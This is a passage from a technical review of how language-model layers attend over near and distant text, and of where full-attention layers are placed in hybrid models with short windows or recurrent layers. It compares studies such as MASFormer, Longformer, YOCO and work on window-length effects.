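The distortion varies a lot between layers. In Mistral 7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that about 60% of all attention in 2,048-token passages from novels went to sinks. The share was 84% at layer 2 but only 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. Suppose that two layers at position 2,000 have sink shares of 84% and 37%, that all of this weight is on the first token, and that the rest goes to text averaging 100 tokens back. Their average distances are

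0.84 × 2,000 + 0.16 × 100 ≈ 1,700

0.37 × 2,000 + 0.63 × 100 ≈ 800

One layer appears to look twice as far back as the other, although both read the same stretch of text.

With sinks excluded, the distribution of attention hardly changed with depth. In every group of layers, 48–57% of the remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. Another 18–19% went to content words further back, and most of the rest went to distant function words such as articles. These shares depend on the definition of a sink, which included newlines and any token that attracted more than 5% of the attention in a passage. This definition could have excluded a few tokens that many positions attended to because their content was useful.

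Even without sinks, the amount of distant attention does not show how useful it is. The study tested usefulness by choosing heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting that the same word would follow it again. Adding the choices of 16 such heads to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The best method of choosing an earlier occurrence without attention raised it by less than 1 point. When the researcher selected the heads separately on two halves of the text, 13 appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32.

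The heads that attended most to distant function words were mainly in layer 0, and following their attention added at most 0.14 points. The lowest layer can therefore attend heavily to distant tokens without improving prediction much. This is consistent with the short spans that low layers learned when distance was penalized.

A partial remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector, as the MicroLens viewer does. A sink with a tiny value vector then counts for little, and nobody has to decide in advance which tokens are sinks. But this still measures only how much a head adds to the residual stream, which later layers may not use.

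### Swapping a word and measuring the effect

A change to the input reveals more than attention weights do, because it captures everything that has reached a position by a given layer. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced one word in a passage with another plausible word and measured how far the activity at later positions changed. Let a(t) be one unit's activity at position t in the original text, and a*(t) its activity after a swap at position k. The effect at distance Δ is

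θ(Δ) = average of |a(k + Δ) − a*(k + Δ)|

over many passages and swaps. Dividing by θ(0), the effect at the swapped word itself, gives the unit's integration window. A value of 0.02 at a distance of 100 means that a swap 100 words back has 2% of the effect of a swap at the current word.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, these windows became longer with depth. A mixture of two curves described them best:

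c × (Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c) × e^(−bΔ)

The exponential part falls to almost nothing within a short distance, while the power-law part has a long tail. The power-law part's median share c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Its tail also became flatter, as the median exponent a fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12. Together, these medians give an influence at a distance of 100 words of about 0.1% for the early layers and about 2.6% for the late layers. These estimates are rough because each combines medians from different layers.

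LLaMA and RoBERTa also had longer windows in their higher layers. In an untrained GPT-2, influence was the same at all distances in every layer, apart from a peak at the swapped word. The stronger influence of nearby words in the lower layers therefore comes from training.

The windows in higher layers also followed the structure of the text more closely. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters and found that a word's influence dropped at the boundary between sentences. The median drop rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. This fits the idea that the network assembles local units first, because a layer has to detect where a sentence ends before it can process the sentence as a unit.

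Even if every layer attended over the same distances, integration windows would grow with depth, because each layer extends the reach of the layers below it, as in a stack of short windows. Longer windows in higher layers therefore do not show that those layers fetch information from further away, and they are compatible with the nearly constant mix of near and distant attention in Mistral 7B. The swaps measure what information has arrived by a certain depth, but attention must be blocked to find which layers fetched it.

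The measure also averages over all kinds of words. Most words 500 positions back have almost no effect on the current prediction, so a few important ones, such as the name Marwick, would barely change the curve.

### Why importance moves to the last word

Rahimi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern, with higher layers depending increasingly on recent words. They measured importance with layer conductance, which estimates how much of a prediction passes through the vector at each position and layer. The method gradually scales the input embeddings from zero to their actual values. Along the way, it adds up how much each vector changes multiplied by how sensitive the prediction is to that change. For position s in layer ℓ,

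C_ℓ(s) = Σ ∫ (∂f/∂h) × (∂h/∂α) dα

where h is one number in the vector at that position, the sum covers all the numbers in the vector, f is the score of the predicted token, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input grows. Within each layer, Rahimi and colleagues scaled the scores so that they add up to 1.

A ten-word window was moved through eight texts, one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in every position. In four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two words accounted for about 30–40% of importance in the early layers, compared with the 20% expected if importance were spread evenly. Their share grew steadily with depth, and in the final layer the last word alone accounted for nearly all the importance.

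Some of this has to happen in any Transformer. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. No attention follows, so the final vectors at other positions can't affect the prediction. The last word must therefore receive all the importance at that depth, even if the prediction depends entirely on the first word of the text.

The recency peak can therefore coexist with long attention spans in higher layers, because conductance assigns importance to the position that currently holds the information, not the one it came from. Suppose a head in layer 20 copies Marwick's name to the current position from 6,000 characters earlier. The distant mention is important below layer 20, and the current position is important above it. Long-range reading thus adds to the recency peak in the layers above the one where it happens. The handoff in Gemma is a sharper version of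 this shift.

The ten-word windows are also too short to contain long-range dependencies. Rahimi and colleagues repeated the main tests with 50 words and found the same growth in recency, but even 50 words fit easily inside the short windows of current hybrid models. The pattern was almost identical when they shuffled the words of a story, with correlations above 0.99 between texts. It therefore describes how these models usually move information towards the last position, regardless of content. It is not a reason to shorten the windows of higher layers, since a layer may have to read distant text to produce the peak that appears in the layers above it.

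## Where full-attention layers are placed in models trained with mixed spans

The designer of a model that mixes full-attention and short-span layers has to decide at which depths to put the full-attention layers. Controlled studies agree that the choice matters, but their results variously favour the top, the middle and the bottom of the network. The choice might still matter less than it does in a finished model, where full attention works best in the layers that learned to look up distant context during training. Tang and colleagues found such layers at early, middle and late depths in a single network. A network trained with the mix in place can learn to do its lookups in whichever layers allow them.

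### Longer windows towards the top

Sukhbaatar and colleagues had found that learned spans tend to be short in low layers and longer higher up. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, turned this into a fixed schedule, with windows that grow from the bottom layer to the top. They compared it with two alternatives in a small character model trained on text8:

| Window, from bottom layer to top | Bits per character |
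|---|---|
| Shrinking from 512 to 32 | 1.24 |
| 230 in every layer | 1.23 |
| Growing from 32 to 512 | 1.21 |

The fixed window of 230 is the average of the windows in the other two models, so all three compute about the same number of attention scores. They also have the same nominal reach, because reach is a sum over the layers and does not depend on their order. The test therefore isolates the effect of depth quite well.

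The evidence is modest. To save computation, the researchers stopped each run after 150,000 steps of the first of five training phases, and they caution in a footnote that the ranking at that point will not match the ranking at the end of training. They had also noticed that a model needs many updates to learn local context before it can use longer context. A schedule that suits local learning could therefore perform best early in training but not at the end. The longest window was also only 512 characters, or fewer than 100 words, so the test provides little evidence about attention over thousands of tokens.

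The finished small models scored 1.10 on text8 and 1.00 on enwik8, while a model of similar size with learned spans scored 1.11 and 1.02, so a simple schedule set by hand did at least as well as spans learned for each head. In the higher layers, two heads also used dilation, which leaves gaps between the positions a head attends to so that it covers a longer stretch with the same amount of computation. This improved the score from 1.21 to 1.20 in the short test runs.

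*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* applies its shrinking windows to models that are already trained and leaves the layers below a chosen depth unrestricted, so it does not contradict this test.

### Full attention at the bottom

Zhang, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Long-Range Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They started from a pretrained 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters and position encodings for only 1,024 tokens. They gave a few layers full attention, limited the others to separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and continued training on texts of 8,192 tokens for 50,000 steps of about a million tokens each. They call the resulting model MASFormer, for "mixed attention spans".

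With l full-attention layers out of L, blocks of m tokens and a text of n tokens, the number of attention scores is

(L − l) × m × n + l × n²

For l = 4 this gives 436 million, or 27% of the 1,610 million that full attention in every layer requires. The table gives perplexity on two collections of scientific papers, with the full-attention layers at the bottom of the network:

| Layers with full attention | Attention scores (millions) | arXiv papers | PubMed papers |
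|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,610 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 671 | 9.63 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 436 | 9.31 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 318 | 10.25 | 8.75 |
| None | 201 | 13.19 | 12.19 |

Four full-attention layers recover about 85% of the difference between none and all 24, though perplexity is still 8% higher than with all 24. Larger blocks work less well for a similar amount of computation. With blocks of 2,048 tokens in every layer, perplexity was 10.75 and 10.13. Eight full-attention layers did slightly worse than four on the arXiv papers, which is probably due to chance in training and suggests that differences of 0.3 are not reliable.

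To find the best depth, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models with different placements to write summaries. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference. QMSum consists of meeting transcripts and GovReport of government reports:

| Layers with full attention | QMSum | GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 8.00 | 28.83 |
| Bottom 12 | 8.70 | 26.26 |
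| Every second layer | 8.19 | 16.04 |
| Bottom 8 | 7.45 | 24.42 |
| Every third layer | 6.94 | 12.37 |
| Middle 8 | 5.99 | 9.01 |
| Top 8 | 4.52 | not given |

They attribute the result to the order of processing. When the bottom layers have full attention, they can pick up long-range signals and reinforce them over several layers before the local layers above use them. When local layers come first, they mix each distant token with its neighbours, which weakens its signal before any layer can retrieve it. On this account, alternating layers do poorly because no run of consecutive full-attention layers reinforces the signal.

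Rae and Razavi proposed almost the opposite. In both accounts, early local layers combine a token with its neighbours. Rae and Razavi suggested that this makes the token easier to find, because letters are combined into a name, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggested that it makes the token harder to find. Neither study measured how easy the tokens were to find. The residual stream is also a reason to doubt strong dilution, since a token's own vector remains in the sum after local attention has added to it.

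The GovReport scores are also odd because the model with eight full-attention layers in the middle scored 9.01, while a model with blocks of 2,048 and no full attention scored 12.31. Placing the full-attention layers in the middle rather than at the bottom lowered ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, by 62% and ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, by 63%. Fluent summaries with wrong facts would probably lose much more on ROUGE-2 than on ROUGE-1. Nearly equal drops are more typical of summaries that are missing, cut short or full of repetition. The placement may therefore have affected whether the model could write a long summary at all, as well as how much of the report it took in.

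### Attention among recurrent layers

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* from scratch on 60 billion tokens, with a context of 8,000 tokens. In their placement tests, the layers without full attention use Mamba, which passes a fixed-size recurrent state from token to token. Mamba has no fixed window, but the researchers found that it draws mostly on nearby text.

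Their most informative test moved a single attention layer through a 13-layer model with about 1 billion parameters. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood in nats:

| Position of the attention layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.771 |
| 2 | 2.754 |
| 3 | 2.748 |
| 4 | 2.742 |
| 7 | 2.741 |
| 9 | 2.740 |
| 11 | 2.741 |
| 12 | 2.746 |
| No attention layer | 2.758 |

In models with two or three attention layers, they started from an even spread through the middle and moved one layer to the front or towards the end:

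| Parameters | Attention layers | One at the front | All in the middle | One towards the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 | 2.750 | 2.735 | 2.740 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 2.750 | 2.733 | 2.735 |
| 350 million | 2 | 2.880 | 2.860 | 2.861 |
| 350 million | 3 | 2.873 | 2.858 | 2.860 |

These differences are small. Moving one layer away from the front lowered the loss from 2.750 to 2.735, which improved perplexity by 1.5%, from 15.64 to 15.41. Going from two attention layers to seven helped less, lowering the loss by 0.010.

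There is one score for each placement and no estimate of the variation between runs, but the results themselves give some idea of it. With the attention layer at positions 4, 7, 9 and 11, the loss varied by only 0.002. If chance often shifted the loss by 0.01, four scores would be unlikely to fall so close together. The front placement was also the worst in every comparison, including those with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers. If placement had no effect and the errors were independent, the probability of this would be

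1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/144 for the larger models

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/126 for the smaller ones

or about 1 in 18,000 for both together. The penalty for putting attention in the first layer is therefore almost certainly real.

The advantage of the middle over the end is much less certain, ranging from 0.001 to 0.005. On a second test text, a collection of books, the end placement was 0.001 better in one of the four comparisons and tied in another. In the single-layer test, any position from about a third of the way up to the second-to-last measured position did equally well. The evidence for avoiding the first layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for using the middle.

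Bae and colleagues suggest that the front placement fails because attention in low layers is spread almost evenly over all tokens, which clashes with Mamba's focus on nearby text. They did observe this even spread, though only in texts of 256 tokens. But ordinary Transformers work well with the same diffuse attention in their low layers. Another possibility is that the first layer mainly has to combine neighbouring tokens, which Mamba does better than attention. This would explain why a model with its only attention layer at the front did worse than one with none, since a useless attention layer should do harm only if it displaces something useful.

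### Why the results conflict

These studies disagree about placing full-attention layers in the middle of the network and, more seriously, about placing them at the bottom. In a character model, Rae and Razavi found the middle clearly worse than the top, and the lowest layers worst. In Bae and colleagues' models the middle was as good as anywhere, and in MASFormer the bottom was best. The set-ups differ in at least four ways that could matter.

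Block attention prevents the first token of each block from attending even to the token just before it. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, measured how this affects perplexity in 20-layer models with 205 million parameters. With short attention in every layer, perplexity was 30.42 for blocks of 128 tokens and 23.31 for sliding windows of the same length. But with full attention in every fourth layer, it was 21.67 for blocks of 192 tokens and 21.29 for windows of 128. Blocks therefore do little harm to average prediction when a model is trained from scratch with regularly spaced full-attention layers.

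Writing a long summary is more sensitive to block boundaries, because one bad transition can spoil everything after it. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens for a GovReport summary, 512 for arXiv and 256 for QMSum. With 1,024-token blocks, a 1,024-token summary almost always crosses a boundary, while a 256-token summary crosses one about a quarter of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' models without full attention fit this explanation well. A window of 1,024 tokens takes as much compute as blocks of 2,048. Compared with the window model, the block model's ROUGE-1 score was 13% higher on QMSum, but 39% lower on arXiv papers and 47% lower on GovReport. Its score relative to the window model fell as the maximum summary length increased.

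Full attention in MASFormer may therefore have helped partly by letting tokens just after a boundary see the few words before it. Low layers probably need those words most, because they are where a network starts to combine neighbouring tokens. If so, the good results from placing full attention in the bottom layers are partly evidence that low layers need *nearby* text, as Rae and Razavi's hypothesis predicts.

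The second difference, adapting a finished model instead of training a new one, may explain why alternating layers did so badly on GovReport. Blocks alone do not explain it, since each full-attention layer restores access to the previous words, and blocks did little harm to Yang's alternating models. MASFormer's low layers had already learned to use neighbouring words at almost every position. Bottom placement preserves that access in the first eight layers, while alternation removes it at every block boundary in some of them. A network trained with blocks from the beginning can learn to use those neighbouring words in the next full-attention layer.

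MASFormer's additional training was long, at about 52 billion tokens, but it does not seem to have changed much. With full attention in the bottom eight layers, the model scored 23.61 on GovReport after fine-tuning alone and 24.42 when the additional training came first. The original weights therefore already suited this placement. Zhang and colleagues do not give the same comparison for other placements, so the additional training might have helped those more. Pretrained models also differ a lot in which layers need full attention, and this study adapted only one model.

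The type of token cannot explain why the bottom was the best position in one study and the worst in others. MASFormer and the models of Bae and colleagues both use subword tokens, but their results differ. Rae and Razavi also found the lowest layers worst when the tokens were whole words. The type of token may well explain the disagreement about the middle, though. With subword tokens, moving a single attention layer from position 1 to position 2 gave more than half of the possible improvement, and moving it to position 4 of 13 gave over 90%. With characters, even the middle of a 24-layer network was too early. A character model has to use its first layers to combine characters into the units that a subword model receives as input.

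Finally, the studies measured success differently. Rae and Razavi, Beltagy and colleagues, and Bae and colleagues judged placements mainly by average prediction quality, while Zhang and colleagues judged them by summary quality and do not report perplexity for each placement. Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that the choice of measure could matter. Increasing the number of full-attention layers from 4 to 12 raised the ROUGE-2 score on arXiv papers from 14.91 to 18.58, although perplexity had stopped improving at 4 layers.

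Yang gives a clearer example of two measures producing different results. When combined with full attention, a repaired form of blocks, in which the first half of each block can also attend to the end of the previous one, had almost the same perplexity as sliding windows (21.27 and 21.29). But it picked the right token from four candidates 81.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for sliding windows. A placement test based only on perplexity could miss a difference of this size.

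Lower placements could also have a real advantage in summarisation, since summaries often combine facts from several parts of a report. But retrieval tests on other models, such as Qwen, have not consistently favoured low layers. A change of measure alone is therefore unlikely to make the bottom the best placement instead of the worst.

The labels also exaggerate the conflict. MASFormer's "bottom 8" of 24 layers extends a third of the way up the network. In tests by Bae and colleagues, a single attention layer at about that height did nearly as well as one at any other position. Only the first two or three layers were clearly poor positions, and MASFormer had five or six full-attention layers above those. In Rae and Razavi's word-level model, the bottom placement used only the first three of 18 layers. Their character-level model is harder to reconcile with MASFormer, because twelve long-range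 memories in the lower half did no better than one in the last layer.

MASFormer's result most likely comes from combining blocks with a pretrained model, with long summaries making the damage visible. A direct test would repeat the summarization experiment with overlapping windows, once in an adapted model and once in a model trained from scratch. The main cause would be blocks if the advantage of the bottom placement disappeared with overlapping windows, or adaptation if it disappeared only with training from scratch.

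### Layouts in current models

Most current models with mixed spans repeat one pattern from bottom to top instead of choosing a depth for each full-attention layer. According to Raschka, Google's Gemma 2 alternated between full attention and a 4,096-token window, and Gemma 3 moved to five window layers for each full one, with a shorter window. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash keeps the five-to-one ratio but shortens the window to 128 tokens. OLMo 3, Arcee's Trinity and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash have three window layers for each full one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, a pattern OpenAI had already used in GPT-3.

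The ratio largely determines how much storage a model saves. If a fraction f of the layers has full attention, the window is W tokens and the text has T tokens, the key-value cache shrinks to

f + (1 − f) × W / T

of its original size, provided that every layer stores vectors of the same width. With 128,000 tokens of text this gives:

| Model | Window layers per full-attention layer | Window (tokens) | Share of full cache |
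|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 1 | 128 | 50% |
| Laguna XS.2 | 3 | 512 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1,024 | 17% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5 | 128 | 17% |

Shortening the window from 1,024 to 128 hardly changes the last column. The formula does not include depth, so this kind of saving is no reason to prefer one placement over another.

Laguna XS.2, a coding model from the European company Poolside, also varies the number of heads by layer. Of its 40 layers, 30 have a 512-token window and 10 have full attention. Raschka notes that the window layers have 64 query heads each and the full-attention layers have 48, while both have 8 key-value heads. Using 48 query heads instead of 64 reduces the number of attention scores in each full-attention layer by a quarter without changing the cache size. The model has more heads in the window layers, where an additional head adds little computation.

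Layouts vary more in models that use recurrence. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several hand-designed layouts. Jamba has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Griffin has two recurrent blocks for each block of local attention. Zamba reuses the same attention block at several depths, so the same weights have to perform lookups for both low and high layers.

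Newer designs often replace full attention with a more efficient mechanism but keep the layout. The hybrid in the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report*, for example, inherits its three-to-one pattern from its predecessor. The report also shows that layers in such a regular pattern can differ widely in how much they attend to distant text. In a single query, where the model retrieved a number from a 16,000-token text, the compressed memory of distant text received 8–14% of the attention in the shallow layers shown and 73–88% in the middle and deep ones.

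### A local lower half and a global upper half

YOCO, short for "You Only Cache Once" (2024), divides the network into two halves instead of repeating a pattern. The layers in the lower half use a sliding window or a recurrent state. One set of key and value matrices turns the output of that half into a cache. Every layer in the upper half attends to this shared cache with its own queries, without storing its own keys and values.

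An 80-layer model of the Llama-3.1-70B type needs about 40 GiB of cache for 128K tokens. With YOCO's design, one full-length cache and 40 layers with 1,024-token windows would need only

0.5 GiB + 40 × 4 MiB ≈ 0.66 GiB

The design also speeds up prefill. The shared cache is complete once the prompt has passed through the lower half, so the upper half has to process only the last prompt token before generation starts.

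These savings require the global half to be at the top. If the order were reversed, the lower layers would each need a full cache or a shared one that had not yet been computed. The layout agrees with Rae and Razavi's finding that long-range attention works well in upper layers, but efficiency alone would explain the choice. Unlike in their models, even the top layers in YOCO attend to vectors from the middle of the network. If YOCO retrieves well, distant text does not need to pass through the whole stack before a model can attend to it.

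HySparse2, which the survey describes, combines this division with a repeating pattern. Its lower part alternates between full attention and sliding windows, and its upper part alternates between full attention and attention to selected tokens. The full-attention layers in the upper part compute their keys and values from vectors the lower part produces. The lower part can therefore attend to distant text too, unlike in YOCO, which should help with questions that require one lookup before another.

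### Ablation and convention

Published tests give more support for the number of full-attention layers in current models than for their positions. According to Raschka, the Gemma 3 team varied the ratio of local to full-attention layers and the window length, and found little effect on perplexity. This result supports using fewer full-attention layers and shorter windows, but it doesn't show whether the remaining full-attention layers should be evenly spaced. Perplexity can also miss differences in retrieval.

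For hybrids with Mamba, experiments by Bae and colleagues support placing attention in the middle layers, as Jamba and other designs had already done. Bae and colleagues also tested layers that combine attention heads and Mamba heads. With three such layers among ten Mamba layers, spreading them through the middle gave a loss of 2.724, compared with 2.728 for placing them next to each other and 2.736 for putting one at each end. With equal numbers of combined and Mamba layers, the losses for the three arrangements were within 0.002 of each other. Position seems to matter less when more layers can attend to distant text.

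The regular three-to-one and five-to-one patterns with sliding windows rest more on convention. None of the placement studies compares them with another arrangement in a subword model trained from scratch with overlapping windows. In the closest evidence, from Rae and Razavi, evenly spaced memories did about as well as memories at the top. Alternation did poorly in MASFormer, but this is weak evidence against current models because MASFormer used blocks and pretrained weights. Yang's small models at least show that the three-to-one pattern can work well. In two matched comparisons, full attention in every fourth layer gave slightly lower perplexity than full attention in every layer (21.27 against 21.52, and 21.22 against 21.38).

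Even spacing is a sensible choice when nobody knows which depth is best, because some full-attention layers will be near any depth that turns out to matter. Giving a few heads in every layer full attention spreads it over even more depths. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* compared this with dedicated full-attention layers in models trained from scratch and found similar losses after enough training, although the model with mixed heads was slower to improve on tokens that depend on distant context.

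In a repeating pattern, each group of layers can begin or end with full attention. Bae and colleagues compared the two orders by alternating attention and Mamba layers and shifting the pattern by one layer. Starting with Mamba lowered the loss by 0.008 in the larger model and 0.019 in the smaller one, with no drawback. Some sliding-window models, such as InfiX-V1, nevertheless have full attention in their first layer. This may raise the loss less in their case, because a full-attention layer can do the same local work as the sliding-window layer it replaces, whereas a Mamba layer works differently.

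## How short-window layers change what full-attention layers learn

All layers of a hybrid model are trained on the same prediction loss. If a window layer can already find the evidence for the next token, having a full-attention layer find it too reduces the loss very little. Window length can therefore affect how well the full-attention layers learn to search distant text, even though it does not change how far they can attend.

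Suppose the ferry story mentions Marwick 1,000 tokens before the model has to predict the name. A layer with a 2,048-token window can look up that mention, but a layer with a 128-token window cannot. In training, the gradient that raises the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is therefore eight times as strong when the window layers leave p at 0.2 as when they raise it to 0.9, and the full-attention layers are the ones that can respond by looking up the name. A head that learns to find a name 1,000 tokens back can probably find one 10,000 tokens back too, so a long window may deprive the full-attention layers of training that would have helped at greater distances.

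### Which layers fetch the distant text

The fullest study of this effect is *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, in which Qiao, Xu and colleagues trained seven kinds of model from scratch. One had full attention in every layer. The other six alternated full attention with either windowed attention (128, 512 or 2,048 tokens) or a recurrent mechanism (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). The main runs had 71 to 217 million parameters, a context of 16,000 tokens and up to 1,000 training tokens per parameter, not counting embeddings.

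After training, the researchers limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers in the largest of these models to about the last 2,048 tokens. In every hybrid, limiting the full-attention layers sharply raised perplexity on the tokens that depend on distant context. Limiting the other layers barely changed it.

The second result had to hold for the window hybrids, because none of their windows is longer than 2,048 tokens. It is more informative for the recurrent hybrids, because a recurrent state could in principle carry information from the whole text. A mask cannot limit how far back such a state reaches, so Qiao and colleagues reset it to zero and rebuilt it from roughly the last 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Predictions hardly worsened, so the recurrent layers had kept little useful information from further back. Each softmax head in these models had a learned sink, an extra term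 in the softmax that absorbs unneeded weight. Hiding the opening tokens therefore probably did less incidental damage than it does in models that use those tokens as sinks.

A second test looked for the layers where the information arrives. Each prompt hid one of eight numbers in 16,000 tokens of repetitive text and asked for it at the end. For every layer, a simple classifier then tried to identify the number from the vector at the last token, where guessing would score 12.5%. These are some of the accuracies in the middle of the 18-layer networks. Layers count from 0, and the hybrids have full attention in the odd-numbered ones:

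| Model | Layer 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 14.5% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 95.3% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| 128-token windows | 39.2% | 33.1% | 76.6% | 61.5% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 85.0% |
| 2,048-token windows | 34.2% | 32.6% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 77.5% |
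| Mamba-2 | 12.5% | 13.8% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 61.7% | 53.6% | 78.2% |

In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers and usually fell in the layers between them. It may fall because later layers mix the number with other information, which makes it harder for a simple classifier to read, so a fall does not mean that the network lost the number.

### Long windows delay retrieval heads

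All seven architectures had nearly the same loss on short web documents. They differed a lot early in training on tokens that need distant context, where the hybrid with 2,048-token windows was clearly the worst. These differences shrank as training went on.

Qiao and colleagues described this by fitting a curve to each architecture,

L(N, D) = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other four constants are free. The second term vanishes as D grows. The first could still leave a permanent gap between architectures, but the fitted curves ended up close together. At the largest size, 665 million parameters, the team trained only the full-attention model and the 128-token hybrid. The convergence of the 2,048-token hybrid at that size is therefore a prediction from smaller models.

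They call the slow start "Large-Window Laziness" and attribute it to the mechanism in the Marwick example. To estimate how much training signal comes from each distance, they measured how strongly the output of Llama-3.1-8B reacts to a small change in the embedding of a token d positions back:

G(d) = average of ‖∂s / ∂e(T − d)‖

Here e(T − d) is that token's embedding, and s is the sum of the model's output scores near the end of the text. G was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens and flat beyond that. A 2,048-token window would therefore cover most of the usable signal, while shorter windows would leave much of it to the full-attention layers.

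The sum s includes the scores of every token in the vocabulary, and adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. G therefore indicates how strongly distant tokens affect the final vectors, which is not quite the same as how much they help prediction. G is also an average, so a few decisive tokens, such as names, would barely affect it.

Tracking the retrieval heads through training gives better evidence. In each hybrid, the team picked the two full-attention heads that put the most weight on the hidden item after training on 200 tokens per parameter, then examined the same heads at earlier checkpoints. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, these heads' attention stayed spread out for longer than in the other five hybrids, and their query and key matrices approached their final values more slowly. In separate runs of 4,000 steps, the main retrieval head of the model with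 2,048-token windows received little effective training for about the first 1,500 steps. Other heads in that model were not delayed, and retrieval heads in models with shorter windows began learning earlier.

At the batch size of the 217-million-parameter model, 1,500 steps is about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1.4% of its longest run. A delay that short should matter little by the end of that run, which is consistent with the convergence.

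The number of full-attention layers also had an effect that faded, but with model size rather than training time. Small models predicted the distant-context tokens less well when they had one full-attention layer for every three window layers than when they had equal numbers of each. The gap closed as the models grew, perhaps because the smallest had only 10 layers and so very few with full attention.

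### Short and randomly varied windows

All of these models are small, and the largest was trained on about 100 billion tokens. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the paper's models have no full attention and instead alternate window layers with xLSTM, a recurrent layer, which is then the only direct route from distant text.

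At 1.4 billion parameters, the hybrid model with 128-token windows beat the one with 2,048-token windows by 16 points on needle-in-a-haystack tests. On short tasks, the model with the longer window did slightly better, scoring 40.9 compared with 39.8. A network with 2,048-token windows in every attention layer and no recurrent layers performed much like the 2,048-token hybrid, which had apparently learned to make little use of its recurrent layers.

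The researchers then varied the window during training. For each batch, the 7-billion-parameter model used a window of 128 tokens with probability 0.75 and one of 2,048 tokens otherwise. For the last tenth of training, the window was always 2,048.

| Window in training | Window in testing | Retrieval | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 34.8 | 48.8 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| 128 or 2,048, at random | 2,048 | 37.9 | 49.5 |

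The last two models have the same design and the same window at test time, so neither can explain the difference in retrieval. Unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from what the recurrent layers had to learn when the window was short during training. This comparison is the clearest evidence for the mechanism, although each score comes from one run.

The benefit is less consistent on more realistic tasks. When Cabannes and colleagues used Gated DeltaNet instead of xLSTM, the model with fixed 2,048-token windows scored 11.4 on LongBench, compared with 9.9 for random windows and 9.1 for short ones. All three scores are low, as expected for models of this size without further training.

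They also trained 1.4-billion-parameter hybrids of window layers and full-attention layers. Longer windows again worsened retrieval, at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This extends the finding of Qiao and colleagues to a model about twice as large as their largest.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about whether the harm lasts may come from their different training lengths. Cabannes and colleagues trained on 150 billion tokens, which is about 107 per parameter for their smaller model and 21 for the larger. In the other study, the gaps were largest at around 100 tokens per parameter and had mostly closed by 1,000. A large model with a limited training budget might stop training before its full-attention layers catch up, and the finished model would then keep the harm.

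### How small a window can be

A window also has to be long enough for local work. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, tried to find the smallest one that would match full attention. Their models have three window layers for every full-attention layer. In each window layer they added a linear attention path that summarises only the tokens that have already left the window:

output = attention over the last W tokens + summary of all earlier tokens

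The model normalises each part before adding them. Both parts use the same query, key and value matrices, so the summary adds almost no parameters. These are results for 12-billion-parameter models with a context of 8,192 tokens:

| Local layers | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| None, full attention throughout | 52.4 | 36.7 |
| 4,096-token window | 50.8 | 35.7 |
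| 2,048-token window | 48.6 | 33.3 |
| 512-token window plus summary | 52.9 | 37.4 |

With a shorter context of 4,096 tokens, shrinking the window to 32 tokens barely changed the average over nine short tasks (62.8, against 62.9 for full attention), though the mathematics score fell from 30.3 to 26.6. Rae and Razavi's best short-range memory was also about 512 positions, but their positions were characters, so the match is probably a coincidence.

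Shorter windows helped here with texts longer than any in training. The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 4,096 tokens at a time. On RULER at 8,000 tokens, the model with 512-token windows scored 66.3 and the model with 1,024-token windows scored 53.9. At 32,000 tokens, they scored 29.6 and 20.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small window forces the local layers to learn to use text outside it. This resembles the argument about retrieval heads, except that the summary path also benefits.

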